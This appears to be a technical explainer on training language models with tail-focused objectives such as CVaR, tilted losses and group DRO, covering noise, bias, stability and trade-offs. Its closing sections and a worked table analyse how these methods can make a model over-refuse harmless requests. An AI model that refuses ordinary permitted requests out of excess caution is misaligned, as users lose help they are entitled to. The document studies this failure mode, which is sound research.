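Larger batches reduce the noise. Levy and colleagues proved that the variance of the batch CVaR gradient is at most proportional to 1/(αn), where n is the batch size. At α = 5%, a developer might therefore need a batch of 1,280 to match the noise of an ordinary batch of 64. This takes less than 20 times the computation, because only the examples in the tail need gradients. If computing a gradient takes twice as much computation as computing a loss, then computing all 1,280 losses and going back over the worst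 64 to get their gradients takes about eight times as much as the ordinary batch.

Levy and colleagues also proved that, for convex losses, getting within ε of the lowest possible CVaR takes on the order of 1/(αε²) examples, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. Lowering α from 5% to 0.05% can therefore require 100 times as many examples. The earlier guarantee for the threshold method was on the order of 1/(α²ε²) examples, and minimizing the mean loss takes on the order of 1/ε².

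### The worst part of a small batch

Ranking losses within each batch also changes the objective. In the set of 100, the CVaR at α = 5% is 3.0. It averages 2.37 in batches of 64, because 60% of those batches contain too few failures to fill the tail, and 2.80 in batches of 640. The tenfold increase in batch size shrinks the error by a factor of about √10, which agrees with the worst-case rate of 1/√(αn) that Levy and colleagues proved. If the losses near the threshold are spread smoothly instead of forming two clusters, the error shrinks faster, as 1/n.

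This bias weakens the tail weighting. In batches of 64, the five failures get 78% of the weight on average instead of 100%. If a failure makes up one example in 5,000, the exact CVaR at α = 0.02% would give it all the weight. But only 1.3% of batches of 64 contain it, so ranking within batches gives it an average weight of 1.3%. Lowering α below 1/n has no further effect, because the tail can't be smaller than one example.

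In practice, the bias may matter less for more common cases. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained image networks. They used two datasets, one combining 60,000 handwritten digits with 600 typed ones, and the other ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. In most cases, batches larger than ten had little bias. The model that minimised the batch objective was closer to the true optimum than the theory guaranteed.

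They also tested a way to remove most of the bias without always using large batches:

1. Choose a batch size at random, with each doubling half as likely as the last, up to a maximum.
2. Compute the CVaR gradient on the whole batch and on each half, and subtract the average of the two halves from the whole.
3. Divide this difference by the probability of having chosen that batch size.
4. Add the result to the gradient from a small batch.

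On average, this gives the gradient for the largest batch size. But step 3 greatly magnifies the rare large batches, and the added noise made training slower than it was with ordinary batches of a well-chosen size.

### Steep tilts and swinging weights

Raising t makes the tilted loss more sharply curved. Li and colleagues, who proposed it as a general training objective, derive the formula

curvature = weighted average of the examples' curvatures + t × weighted variance of their gradients

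The second term is large when examples pull the model in opposite directions. In the earlier case, 99 ordinary requests and one dangerous one look identical to the model, so it refuses all of them with the same probability r. At the best r for a given tilt t, the curvature in the logit is (1 + t) × r(1 − r). At t = 10, the best r is 0.40 and the curvature is 2.6. Gradient descent near this r moves further away from it if the step size exceeds about 0.76. Without the second term, the limit would be about 8.4.

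Li and colleagues prove that for large t the curvature grows in proportion to t, so training needs smaller steps and more of them. Small batches make this worse. For strongly convex losses and a batch size of one, their bound on the squared error contains the factor exp(2t × range of losses). With losses between 0.1 and 3.0, this factor is about 330 at t = 1 and 109,000 at t = 2. The bound is probably very pessimistic, but it shows why a large t needs care.

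Group DRO's weights can swing back and forth between groups because they depend on accumulated losses. Suppose group A's loss exceeds group B's by an average of 1.0 over 100 draws from each, and the step size γ is 0.05. Group A then has 148 times B's weight. If A's loss now falls to 0.5 below B's, A keeps the larger weight for another 200 draws from each group, while B gets worse. B's weight then grows larger than A's.

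### Steadier updates

The running estimate of the tilted loss prevents a batch without failures from causing a full-sized step. Li and colleagues average the exponentials of the losses because this gives an unbiased estimate of the normaliser while the model stays the same, but the estimate lags when the model changes quickly. With t = 2, if the five failing losses drop suddenly from 3.0 to 1.0, the old estimate makes their weights 14 times too small. With λ = 0.1, the weights take about 24 batches to come within a factor of two of their correct values.

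An adjustable CVaR threshold, η, avoids the bias from ranking within batches, but it can also lag. Training lowers the loss on a failing example only while that loss is above η. If η starts at 2.0 and falls by at most 0.01 per update, the losses on failing examples need at least 100 updates to fall from 2.0 to 1.0.

The threshold network that Liu and colleagues use helps most when each tail holds few responses. In their training, the worst 10% of responses to a prompt is only about three, so a threshold based on those alone would be very noisy. The network can also use what it has learned from other prompts and earlier batches. The error in their gradient estimates shrinks as 1/(BN) + 1/B, where B is the number of prompts in a batch and N is the number of responses to each prompt, so more responses per prompt can't fully make up for few prompts.

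Updating the group weights more slowly helps steady group DRO. Ramesh and colleagues used a step size of only 0.0000005 for these weights in their survey experiment, but their losses were very large. Their loss pulls the difference between two log-ratios towards 50, so it starts at 50², or 2,500. After the correction for group size, one pair from Egypt initially multiplies Egypt's weight by about 1.006. When the worst group's validation loss stopped improving, they cut the model's learning rate tenfold and halved the step size for the group weights. They credit these adjustments with keeping training stable.

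Another option is to make the update to a group's weight smaller when that weight is already large, as *CTC-DRO* (2025) does in training speech recognition across languages. A group with a persistently high loss still gets more weight than the others, but is less likely to dominate training.

The smoothing that Fodeh and colleagues added to group DRO also steadies the weights. If a running average gives the newest batch a weight of 10%, random noise in the average is about a quarter as large as in a single batch. Smoothing may matter most for small models. Ordinary group DRO raised F1 scores on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but not on the three smaller ones. Fodeh and colleagues suggest that training is more sensitive to gradient noise at smaller scales.

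A developer can also choose which groups to sample. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, give a method for m groups when there is room for r examples in a round:

1. Draw one group with probability equal to its current weight q_g.
2. If r is at least 2, draw r − 1 of the other groups uniformly at random, without repeats.
3. Draw an example from each chosen group and compute its loss, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
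4. Divide 1 − loss by the probability that the group would be chosen, and add the result to that group's running total.
5. Lower the weights of groups with high totals and raise the others. Update the model with the gradient from the group drawn in step 1.

The uniform draws limit the noise in the estimates for low-weight groups. With ten groups and one draw per round, a group with a weight of 1% appears in 1% of rounds, so each appearance counts about 100 times. With four draws, it appears in 34% of rounds and each appearance counts about three times. When r is 1, the method adds a small constant to the probability in step 4, which reduces the noise but introduces a slight bias.

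For convex losses, Bai and colleagues prove that training on m groups needs on the order of m log m / ε² examples in total, whether each round allows one example or one per group. Earlier methods were designed for those two extremes. Ramesh and colleagues draw pairs from the pooled data, and the number of steps in their guarantee grows in proportion to N/N_g, the size of the pooled data divided by the size of the smallest group. If that group makes up one example in 5,000, the ratio is 5,000, while m log m for ten groups is 23. But sampling a tiny group often means repeating its few examples, which makes memorisation more likely.

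### Time and memory

Changing the weighting rule adds little computation to each step, so most of the added computation comes from extra steps, larger batches and tuning. Li and colleagues report that, in all their case studies, their tilted methods took at most two to three times as long as training on the mean loss.

Liu and colleagues' method took 1.40 hours per 1,000 updates on the 70-million-parameter model, compared with 1.30 hours for hard selection at one fixed risk level. It used about 15 gibibytes of memory at peak, compared with about 13 for hard selection. At those rates, 10,000 updates would take 14 hours with their method, while using hard selection to train five separate models for five risk levels, with 10,000 updates each, would take 65 hours. Ramesh and colleagues report that their experiments on Gemma-2B took three to five hours per random seed on one machine, but they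 don't give separate times for ordinary and group-robust training.

### The price in average performance

Levy and colleagues measured a typical trade-off on ImageNet. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) improved accuracy on the ten worst categories by about four percentage points and cut their loss by 5% to 10%, but average accuracy fell by about one point and average loss rose by up to 10%. On digit classification, DRO cut the loss on the worst group by 17.5% to 27%, with little apparent harm to average performance. These were linear classifiers, so the trade-off might be smaller for a larger model that can fit more of the data.

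The loss of ordinary performance in language models varies widely. Entesari and Fazlyab's gradient filter lowered accuracy on film reviews by less than two points but cut accuracy on school mathematics by more than half. Risk-averse reinforcement learning slightly raised perplexity. Liu and colleagues' film-review score fell by 0.10 when hard selection trained for a smaller tail, but this could easily be noise because the standard deviations across five runs were about 0.25.

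Ramesh and colleagues suggest limiting the cost by mixing the two objectives:

loss = (1 − χ) × Σ μ_g × (average loss in g) + χ × (highest average loss of any group)

The fixed weights μ_g sum to one, and χ lies between 0 and 1. If μ_g is each group's share of the data, χ = 0 gives the mean loss and χ = 1 gives group DRO. Every group has a weight of at least (1 − χ)μ_g, so none drops out of training when χ is below 1. With ten groups, equal μ_g and χ = 0.5, each group has at least 5% of the weight and the group with the highest loss has at most 55%.

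If the 99 ordinary requests form one group and the dangerous request another, with μ_g equal to each group's share, the best solutions are:

| χ | Chance of refusing each request | Loss on the dangerous request | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4.6 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 2.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 26% | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 or more | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Raising χ beyond about 0.5 has no further effect here. Even χ = 0.1 makes the model refuse 11 times as many ordinary requests, because it fails to distinguish them from the dangerous one. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future work, so a developer would have to tune it using measures of both safety and helpfulness.

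### When one group cannot improve

A group that the model can't learn can take most of the weight while the other groups get worse. Suppose refusals in one language are long and varied, so that group's loss is 2.1 and can't go below 2.0. A second group has a loss of 0.9 that could fall to 0.1. With γ = 0.01 and constant losses, after 500 draws from each group the first has about 400 times the weight of the second, even though its loss can fall by only 0.1.

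As a remedy, Słowik and Bottou suggested subtracting each group's best achievable loss, which leaves excess losses of 0.1 and 0.8. After the same number of draws, the second group would have about 33 times the weight of the first.

Słowik, Bottou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Curation*, recommend checking, before using DRO, whether the best loss the model can reach on each group when trained on that group alone is acceptable. If it isn't, subtracting that loss as a baseline would hide the failure, and the developer needs more data or a better model. They also warn against worsening performance on other groups just to match the hardest one. After a trial deployment, they recommend sampling the examples with the lowest accuracy to look for groups the developer missed.

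The baselines are hard to estimate for rare failures. A model trained on 20 examples may memorise them and reach a loss near zero, so the baseline would be too low and the group could dominate again. Held-out examples would give a more realistic estimate, but a very noisy one with so little data. Słowik and colleagues prove that any local minimum of a fixed weighted average of the group losses is also a local minimum of DRO with suitable baselines, so the choice of baselines determines which differences between groups the developer accepts.

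### Refusing harmless requests

A model can learn to over-refuse even when it can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Suppose the training data include harmless requests, the loss on each is −log(probability of answering), and the CVaR threshold is 1.0. The loss on a harmless request can then rise to 1.0, where the model refuses it 63% of the time, without affecting the objective. Adding some of the mean loss to the objective would discourage these refusals even below the threshold. If the data contain only dangerous requests, no reweighting can discourage over-refusal.

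Reinforcement learning has a similar problem if the reward measures only harmlessness, because refusing everything gives an excellent CVaR. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that too much caution can reduce helpfulness and diversity, and they suggest larger values of α for casual conversation and creative writing. But their harmfulness score doesn't penalise needless refusals, so it can't show how much a smaller α reduces helpfulness.

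The clearest figures on refusals come from Hu and colleagues' adversarial training. On Llama3-8B, training on worst-case changes to the prompts added more refusals of harmless requests than training on generated prompts did. We can't infer from these figures how many such refusals CVaR, tilting or group DRO would add.
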